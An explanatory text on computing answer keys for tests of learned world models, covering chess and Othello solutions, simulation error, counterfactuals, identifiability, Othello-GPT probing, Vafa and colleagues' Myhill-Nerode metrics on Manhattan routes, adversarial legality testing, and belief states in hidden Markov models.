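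Tablebases have shown that some human judgments about chess endgames were wrong. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the attacker can't break. According to *Brace of bishops*, a chess column in The Spectator, chess theorists still considered this ending a draw in 1975. Tablebases then showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to either capture the knight or give mate, and 78 moves to finish the game with mate. The partial eight-piece tablebase also shows that Tigran Petrosian missed a win when he drew with Viktor Korchnoi in 1976.

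The longest forced wins are well beyond what a person could work out. This table gives the longest win found for each number of pieces, including kings.

| Pieces | Moves to checkmate | Moves to checkmate or a change of material |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 115 | 115 |
| 6 | 262 | 243 |
| 7 | 549 | 517 |
| 8 | Not established | 584 |

The right-hand column gives the number of moves to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the physicist Marc Bourzutschky explains why he prefers this measure. In the 549-move record, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the real difficulty lies in the ending that follows. When moves are counted to mate, adding captures or promotions at the start can therefore lengthen a record. Bourzutschky found the 584-move win in his search of eight-piece endings without pawns.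 People had speculated that eight pieces would produce wins of more than 1,000 moves, because earlier records had roughly doubled with each extra piece.

Consistency checks prove more about a tablebase than about a playing engine, because a tablebase starts from checkmates, whose values are certain. If a program confirms that every win in n moves leads to a position correspondingly closer to mate, that every defence fails in the positions marked as losses, and that every draw is consistent with the positions one move away, then the tablebase's values are correct.

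The result still depends on the exact rules, so an answer key has to use the same rules as the question. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so some of the two-bishop positions that are wins in a table that ignores this rule become draws in one that applies it.

### Solving Othello without listing every position

Othello has an estimated 10²⁸ positions, too many to store in a table. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claims to have proved that the standard 8 × 8 game is a draw under perfect play, as human experts had predicted. He used alpha-beta search, which works forward from the start and skips moves that cannot change the result. For example, to prove that Black can avoid losing, the search must cover every reply by White but needs to find only one Black move that avoids a loss at each turn.

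Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations as one and leaving out positions with no legal move. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the value of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated values, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. Proving those values required exact results for about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. All 2,587 estimates were correct.

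A faulty processor or memory chip could have introduced an error. Takizawa considers it extremely unlikely that such an error changed the result, because most of the work ran on error-correcting memory, and he has published the code and outputs for others to check. The more important limitation for an answer key is that the proof gives only the value of the starting position and a strategy that never loses from there, which game theorists call a weak solution. A strong solution would give the value of every position, as a chess tablebase does for the endings it covers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained their Othello network on games of random legal moves, and most positions from such games would need a new search to find their values.

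### Repeated simulation

When a world involves chance and has too many states for exact calculation, the experimenter can estimate the probability of an event by running the world many times and counting how often the event occurs. If the walker starts at 1 and reaches position 5 within twelve moves in 3,000 of 10,000 simulated runs, the estimated probability is 0.3. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimate and n is the number of runs. Here it is √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000), or about 0.005.

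The walker's world is small enough to check this. Following the probability of each position through twelve moves gives an exact answer of 0.295, about one standard error below the estimate. In a larger world there would be no exact answer to compare with, so the answer key should include the standard error of each estimate. A key with a standard error of 0.005 cannot show whether a model that answers 0.297 is better than one that answers 0.302. In a key of 1,000 answers estimated this way, about 50 will be off by more than two standard errors.

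Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs, or a million in this case. The probability of a rare event is even harder to estimate. If something happens once in a million runs on average, 10,000 runs have only a 1% chance of including it. An experimenter who never sees it can say with reasonable confidence only that its probability is below about 0.0003, which may be useless for a question about a rare disaster.

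### Counterfactual replay

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past run if one thing had been different and everything else, including the chance events, had stayed the same. Computing the answer takes three steps: recovering the chance events of the original run, changing the one thing, and running the program again with the same chance events.

Suppose the walker starts at position 1 and draws R, R, L. It goes to 2, then 3, then back to 2. If the first R had been "stay", it would have remained at 1, gone to 2 on the next R and returned to 1 on the L, so the counterfactual answer is position 1.

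This question differs from "Where does the walker end up if it stays on its first move?", which leaves the later moves to chance. The answer to that second question is a probability of 5/12 for position 1, 5/12 for position 2 and 1/6 for position 3. A model could get these probabilities right without being able to work out what would have happened in the original run.

"Chance included" needs an exact meaning too. The walker's program might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick from the legal moves, in the order L, stay, R. Take another run from position 1, in which the numbers 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 produce R, stay, R and the walker ends at 3. Now change the first move to "stay":

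- Keeping the later moves fixed gives stay, stay, R, and the walker ends at 2.
- Keeping the random numbers fixed gives stay, R, R, and it ends at 3. At position 1 there are only two legal moves, so 0.6 now falls in the upper half and selects R.

Both readings of the question are reasonable, so its wording has to specify one. Keeping the moves fixed can also be impossible, because a recorded L might become illegal after the change.

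If the creatures in a survival game share one sequence of random numbers, removing a zombie changes which numbers the others get, and this may change events on the far side of the map for no reason a player would recognise. The experimenter can avoid this by giving each creature its own sequence.

Lin answers counterfactual questions about Scratch projects by replaying them with one thing changed, such as an action, a variable's starting value, an object's position or the threshold in a rule. In the basket game, pressing the right arrow makes the basket catch an apple. The catch raises the score from 7 to 8 and triggers a message that makes a penguin change costume. If the basket had started at x = 100 instead of 208, it would have moved to 140 and touched nothing, so the score would have stayed at 7 and the penguin would not have changed costume. Each replay takes milliseconds. Real events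 can't be replayed this way, because no one has a complete record of the chance involved or a way to run them again.

### How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic world, two runs that start a small distance δ apart are about δ × e^(λt) apart after t steps, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average exponential growth rate. Predictions stop being useful when this distance reaches Δ, the largest error acceptable for the question, so the usable horizon is about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) steps.

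A standard example is the logistic map at r = 4, a world whose state is one number x between 0 and 1 that becomes 4x(1 − x) at each step. For this map λ is ln 2, so small errors double at each step on average. Runs that start from 0.3 and 0.3001 reach about 0.55 and 0.15 after twelve steps. Double-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of about 2⁻⁵³, so the horizon is about 53 steps if the tolerated error Δ is 1, and about 46 if it is 0.01.

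More precise arithmetic keeps the calculation accurate for longer, but each extra binary digit adds only about one step. Finding the true value after 1,000 steps therefore takes somewhat more than 1,000 binary digits, which is easy for one number but requires a lot of computation for a detailed fluid simulation. If the question is about the double-precision program itself, an exact replay gives the correct answer at any step because it reproduces the program's rounding errors.

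The learner usually has a much shorter prediction horizon than the experimenter. If it sees x rounded to three decimal places, its starting error is up to 0.0005 and its horizon is about 11 steps, so asking it for the exact value after 40 steps would test nothing. Questions about long-run behaviour are still useful. From almost any starting point, the logistic map spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, and a model can learn this without being able to predict any specific value far ahead.

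### Questions no program can answer

Some questions have no general method for answering them, even in worlds with very simple rules and no randomness. Conway's Game of Life takes place on an unlimited grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The question "Will this pattern ever die out?" is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every starting pattern.

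No program can always predict whether a pattern in Conway's Game of Life will die out, because people can build computers out of Life patterns. A pattern can carry out any calculation and then destroy itself if the calculation finishes, so such a program could also predict whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

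Despite this limit, many individual patterns are easy to settle, and the experimenter can always find out whether a pattern dies out within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. If a pattern eventually dies out, a long enough simulation will confirm it. But simulation cannot in general confirm that a pattern never dies out, so a "never" in the answer key is a guess if it is based only on the pattern surviving a million steps.

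On a finite grid, the question is decidable in principle because there are finitely many patterns, so the world must eventually repeat one. The Autumn worlds all have finite grids, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. But a 16 × 16 Life grid has 2²⁵⁶ patterns, about 10⁷⁷, so a simulation may not reach a repeat within a human lifetime.

### Defining everyday words

A program can answer a question only if every word in it is defined in terms of the program's state. "Is the walker at position 5?" meets this condition, but "Is the player in danger?", asked about a survival game, first needs a definition of "danger". It could mean that a zombie is within three cells, or that the player has at least a 10% chance of dying within the next 50 steps, given a stated way of choosing actions. If the player is sealed inside a stone shelter with a zombie just outside, the answer is yes under the first definition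 and probably no under the second. The experimenter can calculate either answer exactly, but can't determine from the program which definition matches what people mean by "danger".

The answer key therefore depends on human judgement again. A model that uses the word in its ordinary sense could lose marks under a crude definition, even if every calculation behind the key is correct. Stating the definition in the question avoids this, but then the test no longer measures whether the model connects the word to the world by itself. The experimenter can instead write several plausible definitions and keep only the cases on which they agree. This makes the key fairer but drops the borderline cases, which are often the most interesting.

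### Answers that the data do not determine

The experimenter knows the program, but the learner has only the data it was given. An answer is identifiable if those data are in principle enough to determine it. If a learner has seen only moves in the middle of a world, the question of whether that world is a line or a ring has a definite answer, but the answer isn't identifiable from those moves.

Consider a world with a lamp, a red button and a blue button. Red switches the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. In every training run, someone presses red and nobody presses blue. Two programs fit these data perfectly:

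- In program A, blue does nothing.
- In program B, blue turns the lamp off.

Suppose the lamp is on and the test question is whether it will still be on after someone presses blue. If the true program is B, the answer computed from it is "no". But the learner's evidence does not settle the question, so a learner that answers "no" is right only by luck, and one that answers "yes" has not misused the evidence. More runs of the same kind would not settle it either.

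The fair answer is a probability. If the experimenter drew the world from a family in which 70% of the programs are like A and 30% are like B, the lamp has a 30% chance of going off. The training data do not change this chance, because both programs were equally likely to produce that data. A learner that has seen many other worlds from the family could estimate the 30%, and should score best by answering with it.

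Partial evidence changes the probability of each program without ruling either out. Suppose that in program B the blue button works only half the time, and that someone pressed it three times during training while the lamp was on, and the lamp stayed on. This outcome is certain under program A and has a probability of 1/8 under program B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B falls from 0.3 to (0.3 × 1/8)/(0.3 × 1/8 + 0.7 × 1), or about 0.05. The chance that the next press turns the lamp off is half of that, about 0.025. The same calculation, applied to hidden states instead of unknown programs, gives the belief states used to test predictions under partial observation.

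Calculating these probabilities requires knowing the family and how often each program occurs in it. If the learner has no information about either, no single figure is correct, and it seems wrong to mark it down for failing to guess the experimenter's choice. The experimenter can then drop the question or let the learner answer that it can't tell. If the test permits exploration, it is even better to let the learner press the blue button.

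Some counterfactual questions can't be settled even by unlimited exploration. Suppose a world has a red button and a blue button, only one can be pressed at each step, and either one lights a lamp at random half the time. In one program, a coin toss at each step makes both buttons work on heads and neither on tails. In another, heads makes only red work and tails makes only blue work. If red lit the lamp on a given step, blue would also have lit it under the first program but not under the second. No experiment can distinguish the programs, because they give the same probabilities for everything that can be observed when only one button is pressed at a time.

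Lin separates the two issues in the Scratch tests. Each item has a unique answer given the full program, but the main tests hide the program. A model that gets the basket's new position wrong may not know the rule or may have failed to apply it. Lin therefore also runs the tests with the program visible, which makes every answer identifiable.

When the program has to stay hidden, an experimenter can look before the test for unidentifiable questions, whose answers the training data don't determine. The experimenter uses the generator that produced the true program to produce thousands of alternatives, runs each under the training conditions, and keeps those that reproduce the learner's data. If the remaining programs all give the same answer to the test question, that answer is probably identifiable within that family of programs. Otherwise, the share of programs giving each answer estimates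 the probability to list for it in the answer key. In a large family, very few alternatives may reproduce the data exactly. The experimenter then has to construct them by changing only those rules of the true program that never came into play during training.

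## Testing a sequence model against a world of fixed rules

In chess and Othello, the moves so far determine the position and which moves are legal, so a short program can check the moves chosen by a network that has seen only lists of moves. Early experiments tested whether the network's next move was legal and whether experimenters could recover the board from its internal activity. Networks did well on both tests, but later work showed that a network can pass them without learning the rules.

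### Legal moves in chess and Othello

Toshniwal and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 chess games. For each of 1,000 test positions, 51 to 100 moves into a game, they gave it the moves so far and the starting square of the piece that moved next. The destination it ranked highest was legal 97.7% of the time. When they instead gave it the square of a different piece that could also move, this fell to 91.9%. A network trained on only 15,000 games scored 74.0% and 65.5% on the same two tests.

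Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether the network could identify all of a piece's legal destinations. If a piece had five, they checked how many of the network's top five predictions were among them, and on average about 85% were. They expected this gap because the training games came from real play, where people choose sensible moves, so its training data contained far fewer moves that were legal but pointless.

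Li and colleagues found even lower error rates with their Othello network, Othello-GPT. After training on games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set. The network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen.

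### Reading the board from the network's activations

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with one additional layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best point in the network. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified about 25%.

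A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations. They adjusted them until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Editing reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

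*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, and the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly as "mine", "yours" or "empty", compared with about 75% as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. The generating program gives the true colour of every disc, but the experimenter still has to guess how a network might store it.

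The network seems to use some shortcuts alongside its internal board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found a correct list of legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. When few squares are empty, simpler clues may be enough to tell which are playable. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in late positions, so the network seems to use it there too.

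### Does Othello-GPT have a board or a set of heuristics?

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Othello-GPT works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area, instead of one compact procedure. One reader replied that this may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. That is plausible because a transformer would need a layer for every move to update the board move by move, as a person would. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game can have 60 moves.

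Later work has mostly supported the view that the network learns the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with similar internal features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two accounts, describing a network that first updates a board and then uses it to predict moves, while individual neurons follow simple rules. In philosophy, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the network as a convincing example of an internal model, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that it learns a hidden model of the rules as well as the board. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), however, objects that a recovered board applies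 to only one game and lacks the mechanism that generates the moves.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a "world model". The editing experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses that encoding, and it could compute the board with a collection of local rules. But such rules might work in ordinary games and fail in unusual ones. To find out, the experimenter has to test the network's behaviour over many possible continuations.

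### Finite automata and the Myhill-Nerode theorem

Vafa and colleagues proposed such a test in 2024 for any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. This automaton has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, a starting state and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. Some states are "accepting", which here means the run so far is legal. An illegal move leads to a "reject" state, which no move can leave. The five-position line is an automaton with six states: the five positions and the reject state.

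The test is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Two runs are equivalent if every continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a world's legal runs exactly when all possible runs fall into finitely many groups of equivalent runs. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group, so for any two states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. That continuation may be several moves long.

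Positions 2 and 3 on the line show why the length of the move sequence matters. The walker can move left, stay or move right from either, so a network could confuse the two positions without losing any points on a test of the next move. Longer sequences distinguish them. L L is legal from position 3 but not from position 2, where the first L takes the walker to the end of the line, and R R R is legal from 2 but not from 3.

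The theorem also shows which worlds the test can't cover. If the line had no right-hand end, a walker that started at 1 and made n moves to the right could then make at most n consecutive moves to the left. Each value of n would allow a different set of continuations, so no finite automaton could describe this world.

### How a network can predict legal moves without learning the rules

Vafa and colleagues proved that a network has recovered the automaton exactly if it is right about every possible next move after every possible run. A network with 99% accuracy may still be far from recovering it. On the five-position line, "stay" is always legal, so a network that always predicted "stay" would score 100% on the test that Toshniwal, Li and their colleagues used, which checks only whether the top prediction is legal.

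In cumulative Connect 4, a variant in which players fill the whole grid, no move is always legal. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, each of its seven columns can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and a column is unavailable only when it is full. If every combination of heights is equally likely, a given column is full in one state out of 1,001, so a player who picks a column at random without looking at the board makes a legal move about 99.9% of the time. A network that gave every column a probability of 1/7 would therefore get an almost perfect score without containing any information about the board.

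### Sequence compression and sequence distinction

Vafa and colleagues' tests compare which continuations a network accepts after two different runs. A network gives some probability to every move, so they count a move as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold, usually 1%. They count a continuation as accepted if the network accepts each of its moves in turn.

Sequence compression uses two runs that end in the same state. On the five-position line, R and R R L both lead from position 1 to position 2, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues score a pair of runs 0 if they find any continuation that the network accepts after one run and rejects after the other, and 1 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score over many pairs.

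Sequence distinction uses two runs that end in different states. The comparison depends on the Myhill-Nerode boundary, which is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second. "Shortest" means that the continuation would be legal from both states without its last move. For positions 3 and 2, in that order, the boundary contains three continuations of up to three moves:

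- L, L
- L, stay, L
- stay, L, L

The network has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first run and rejects after the second. Two numbers compare it with the true one:

- **Boundary recall** is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first run and rejects after the second.
- **Boundary precision** is the share of the network's boundary that is in fact legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

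Suppose the first run is R R L R, which ends at position 3, and the second is R, which ends at position 2. A network handles L L correctly but wrongly accepts, after both runs, the two continuations that contain a "stay", so its recall is 1/3. It also wrongly rejects R R after the second run, although the walker could go from 2 to 4. Its boundary therefore consists of L L and R R, but only L L belongs there, so its precision is 1/2.

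The random Connect 4 player shows why both tests are necessary. It accepts every continuation after every run, so it treats equivalent runs identically and gets a perfect compression score. But it never distinguishes between two different boards, so its recall is 0.

A large world has too many continuations to check them all, so to test compression, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one run and checked whether it accepted them after the other. The test is strict because a single failure gives a score of 0, and sampling more continuations could lower the score but not raise it.

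### The street map of Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links and took start and end points from real taxi rides. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then a compass direction for each link, then an end marker. The network is not given a map. Each state of the automaton combines the current intersection with the destination, because the destination determines when the route may end. This gives about 21 million states.

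They built three training sets:

- 2.9 million shortest routes between the points in the taxi data;
- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which they lengthened the streets at random to imitate traffic;
- 91 million random walks through the streets.

All three networks appeared to have learned the city's layout. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of points were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. The table also gives results for the two older tests and the new measures.

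| Training data | Top next direction is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could usually read the taxi's location from the last layer, yet the networks trained on shortest routes almost never treated two ways of reaching the same place as equivalent. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a network uses the state consistently.

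The random-walk network's compression precision of 0.50 means that for half of the states tested, at least one of the sampled continuations exposed a difference. It does not mean that the network had learned half of the map. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next direction, this network scored 100%.

The amount of data does not seem to explain the random-walk network's advantage, although it had more sequences to learn from. Both networks had 1.5 billion parameters. Vafa and colleagues made five training passes through the noisy routes and one through the random walks, so the noisy-route network processed about 8.4 billion symbols and the random-walk network about 4.7 billion. The noisy-route network still did far worse, probably because even noisy routes always head sensibly towards their destination and leave out many legal turns.

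Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, suggest that the compression is poor because a transformer can look back at every earlier symbol, so next-token prediction alone does not require it to summarise the past in a compact state. They add a second task, in which the network learns to predict its next internal state using only its present state and the next symbol. They report gains over ordinary training on several benchmarks, including tests of world modelling.

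### Reconstructed maps and detours

Vafa and colleagues made the errors visible by drawing the map that each network's routes implied. Their program keeps the intersections in their real places and follows each generated route, drawing each street the route takes if that street exists. Otherwise, it adds a false street in the direction the route gives, choosing the one that lets the rest of the route continue for longest. In the main version, an intersection can have at most four outgoing streets, and a street can be at most half a mile long.

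The map reconstructed for the random-walk network has streets that leave an intersection facing northwest but end up east of it, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. The program also failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues inserted random mistakes into correct routes, at the same rate as the network's, and reconstructed a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips by a system with the right map. But the false streets also depend on the program's choices, so the network's reconstructed map shouldn't be taken as a picture of something stored inside it.

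The detour test is more relevant to practice. While a network generated a route, the experimenters sometimes replaced its chosen direction with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the routes from the shortest-path network were valid. When each direction had a 1% chance of being replaced, this fell to 69%, and at 10% to 8%. A typical shortest route has a little under 40 directions, so at the 1% rate only about a third of the trips would have included a detour, and most of those must have failed.

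The random-walk network handled detours much better. Its routes were valid 99% of the time when 1% of directions were replaced with random detours, and still 74% of the time when 75% were replaced. This fits its better scores on the new measures, but it also shows that a network can fail the compression test for half of the states and still recover from nearly all occasional detours.

### Random games, championship games and seating puzzles

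Vafa and colleagues then tested the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. In a version of the detour test, replacing 10% of moves with other legal ones left only 5% of the championship network's games fully legal. For the other network, at least 96% of games were fully legal in every condition.

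This strongly supports the view that Othello-GPT learned the board well enough to treat different move sequences that reach the same position alike, at least when it trained on random games. It is weaker evidence about random data in general, because the random set contained nearly 180 times as many training games as the championship set. The quality of a network's world model also affects how well the network adapts to new tasks, which experimenters can test on Othello by training the network further.

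The final experiment gave existing language models puzzles in words and let them reason step by step before answering. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 2" narrow down the arrangement. The state is the set of arrangements that are still possible. "Person B is two seats away from Person C" leads to the same state as the statement about A, because B and C must take the end seats, which leaves seat 2 for A. A model that represents the seating coherently should allow the same further statements after either one.

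Most of the models could solve fully specified puzzles, and GPT-4 solved all of them, but its compression precision was 0.21. The highest compression precision among the eight models was 0.53, for the largest version of Qwen 1.5, and none had a distinction recall above 0.57. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But they show that large language models, like small networks trained on one game, can solve a task without treating equivalent descriptions alike.

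### What counts as accepting a move

All of these scores depend on the threshold at which a network "accepts" a move. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests at other thresholds, using smaller samples. This table shows the results for the random-walk network.

| Minimum probability | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
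| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A very low threshold makes the network accept nearly everything, so equivalent runs look alike, but so do many that are not equivalent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network has an incoherent world model at every threshold. That is correct in that no row is perfect, but the third row is much better than the one they use for their main results. How far the network falls short therefore depends partly on the threshold the experimenter chose.

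The threshold causes a different problem for networks trained on purposeful data. A network trained only on shortest routes should give a turn off the shortest route a probability near zero, even if the turn is legal. The test then counts the turn as rejected, although the network may have learned only that drivers don't take it. This could explain some of the low distinction recall. It is a weak explanation for the low compression scores, because the shortest route from a given corner to a given destination is the same however the driver reached that corner.

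### Playing chess against the network

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, avoid the threshold by checking only the network's top choice. They call a network "sound" if that choice is legal after every legal run that can continue. To look for a counterexample in chess, they have an opponent play White against the network, using only legal moves. The opponent succeeds if the network ever makes an illegal move. This method needs only a program that can list the legal moves, so it also works in worlds that no finite automaton can describe. Worlds with random transitions need different tests, which compare probabilities.

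None of the 24 networks was sound. The most effective opponent chose whichever legal move made some illegal reply most probable. Against networks trained on random games, it succeeded at least 97% of the time. One counterexample shows that a network is unsound, but failing to find one does not prove that it is sound.

Soundness is also much weaker than the property Vafa and colleagues test. The network that always answers "stay" on the five-position line is perfectly sound. Balogh and Jelasity accept this limit because of earlier theoretical results. Under reasonable assumptions, a model can learn to produce only valid sequences, but it cannot in general learn exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even for finite automata.

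They also revisit whether networks use the board that a probe finds. One of their opponents chose the moves that made a linear probe most wrong about the position. If the network relied on that board, it should have made illegal moves more often. But against ordinary next-token networks trained on random games, this opponent caused illegal moves less often than one that moved at random. They conclude that the boards their probes extract play no causal part in most of the networks' predictions. This doesn't refute the Othello editing experiments, which changed activations throughout the network, because the chess probes read only the last layer and a network could have used the board in an earlier one.

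Their results also complicate the case for random training data. This table gives the share of games in which networks with the same design, trained by next-token prediction, made an illegal move. In the right-hand column, White plays the legal move to which the network assigns the highest probability.

| Training games | White moves at random | White plays the network's preferred moves |
|---|---|---|
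| 500,000 random | 95% | 42% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 17% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82% | 51% |
| 8 million by the engine Stockfish against other engines | 15% | 19% |
| 16 million by people on Lichess | 11% | 29% |

With 500,000 games each, the network trained on purposeful play did better against random moves and worse against its own preferred ones. With larger training sets, the networks trained on purposeful play did far better against a random opponent, the reverse of what happened with detours in Manhattan and Othello. They may have checkmated the random opponent sooner and so had fewer chances to make an illegal move. The distinction test also requires a network to recognise many legal moves, and random games include moves that no good player would make. To avoid an illegal move, a network needs only one legal reply in each position, which it may be able to learn from good play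 alone.

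## Testing predictions in worlds with chance and hidden state

When a world has random transitions or hides part of its state, the same history can lead to several futures. Suppose a zombie is equally likely to move left or right, and on the recorded run it moves left. An answer key that lists only "left" penalises a model for correctly giving each direction a probability of one half. Marking by squared distance is worse, because the guess that scores best on average puts the zombie in the middle, where it never goes. The experimenter can get a better target from the generating program by computing the belief state, which is the correct probability of each hidden state given all observations so far, and then the exact probability of each possible next observation.

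### Updating a belief

One example world has two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a symbol, then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other with probability 0.1. The symbol is 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and otherwise 0. This is a hidden Markov model because the next state depends only on the current one, and the learner sees only the symbols, which are a noisy signal of the current state.

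Suppose A and B are equally likely at the start, and the first symbol is 1.

1. Multiply the probability of each state by its probability of emitting a 1, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Divide by the total, 0.5. A now has a probability of 0.8.
2. Allow for the transition. The world is in A at the next step if it was in A and stayed or was in B and switched, so the probability of A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
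3. Average over the states to predict the next symbol. It is 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

Each new symbol repeats the cycle, starting from the latest probability of A.

| Symbols so far | Probability of A after the last symbol | After the transition | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| 1, 1 | 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1, 0 | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.460 |
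| 0, 1 | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.540 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order, so a model that only counts 1s can't get both right. However long a run of 1s gets, the learner should never assign another 1 a probability above about 0.723, because the world may have just switched.

The fair target depends on the symbols the learner has seen, not on the true hidden state. If the world was in A when it emitted the first 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.74, but nobody could know that from the symbols alone, so the fair answer is still 0.644. If the learner can act, the second step uses the transition probabilities for the action it chose. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) defines an agent's beliefs this way, from its history of actions and observations.

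### Scoring by divergence

Accuracy is a poor score here. If the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.644, models that give it a probability of 0.51, 0.644 or 0.99 will all guess "1" and all be right 64.4% of the time. The usual alternative is log loss, −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the symbol that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much of the expected log loss is due to errors in the model's probabilities. If p is the true probability of each symbol and q is the model's, the divergence is the sum over symbols of p × log₂(p/q). It is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

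| Model's probability of a 1 | Expected loss, in bits | Divergence, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.644 | 0.939 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.939 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 2.375 | 1.435 |

The expected loss is always the divergence plus 0.939 bits, the entropy of the next symbol, so no model can have an expected loss below 0.939 bits. Over a long run, the lowest possible average loss in this world is about 0.91 bits per symbol, and a model that always answers 0.5 loses exactly 1 bit. A model with a loss of 0.92 has therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. Without the program, an experimenter could not tell this model from a bad model of a more predictable world.

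Having the program also removes most of the noise from the test. Detecting a difference of 0.0001 bits from recorded symbols alone would require an enormous number of them, but the divergence can be computed directly from the two sets of probabilities.

### The fractal of beliefs in Mess3

A good score shows that a network predicts well, but it doesn't show how the network does so. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the belief state inside the network. Their main world, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the symbol belonging to its new state with probability 0.85, or either of the other two symbols with probability 0.075 each.

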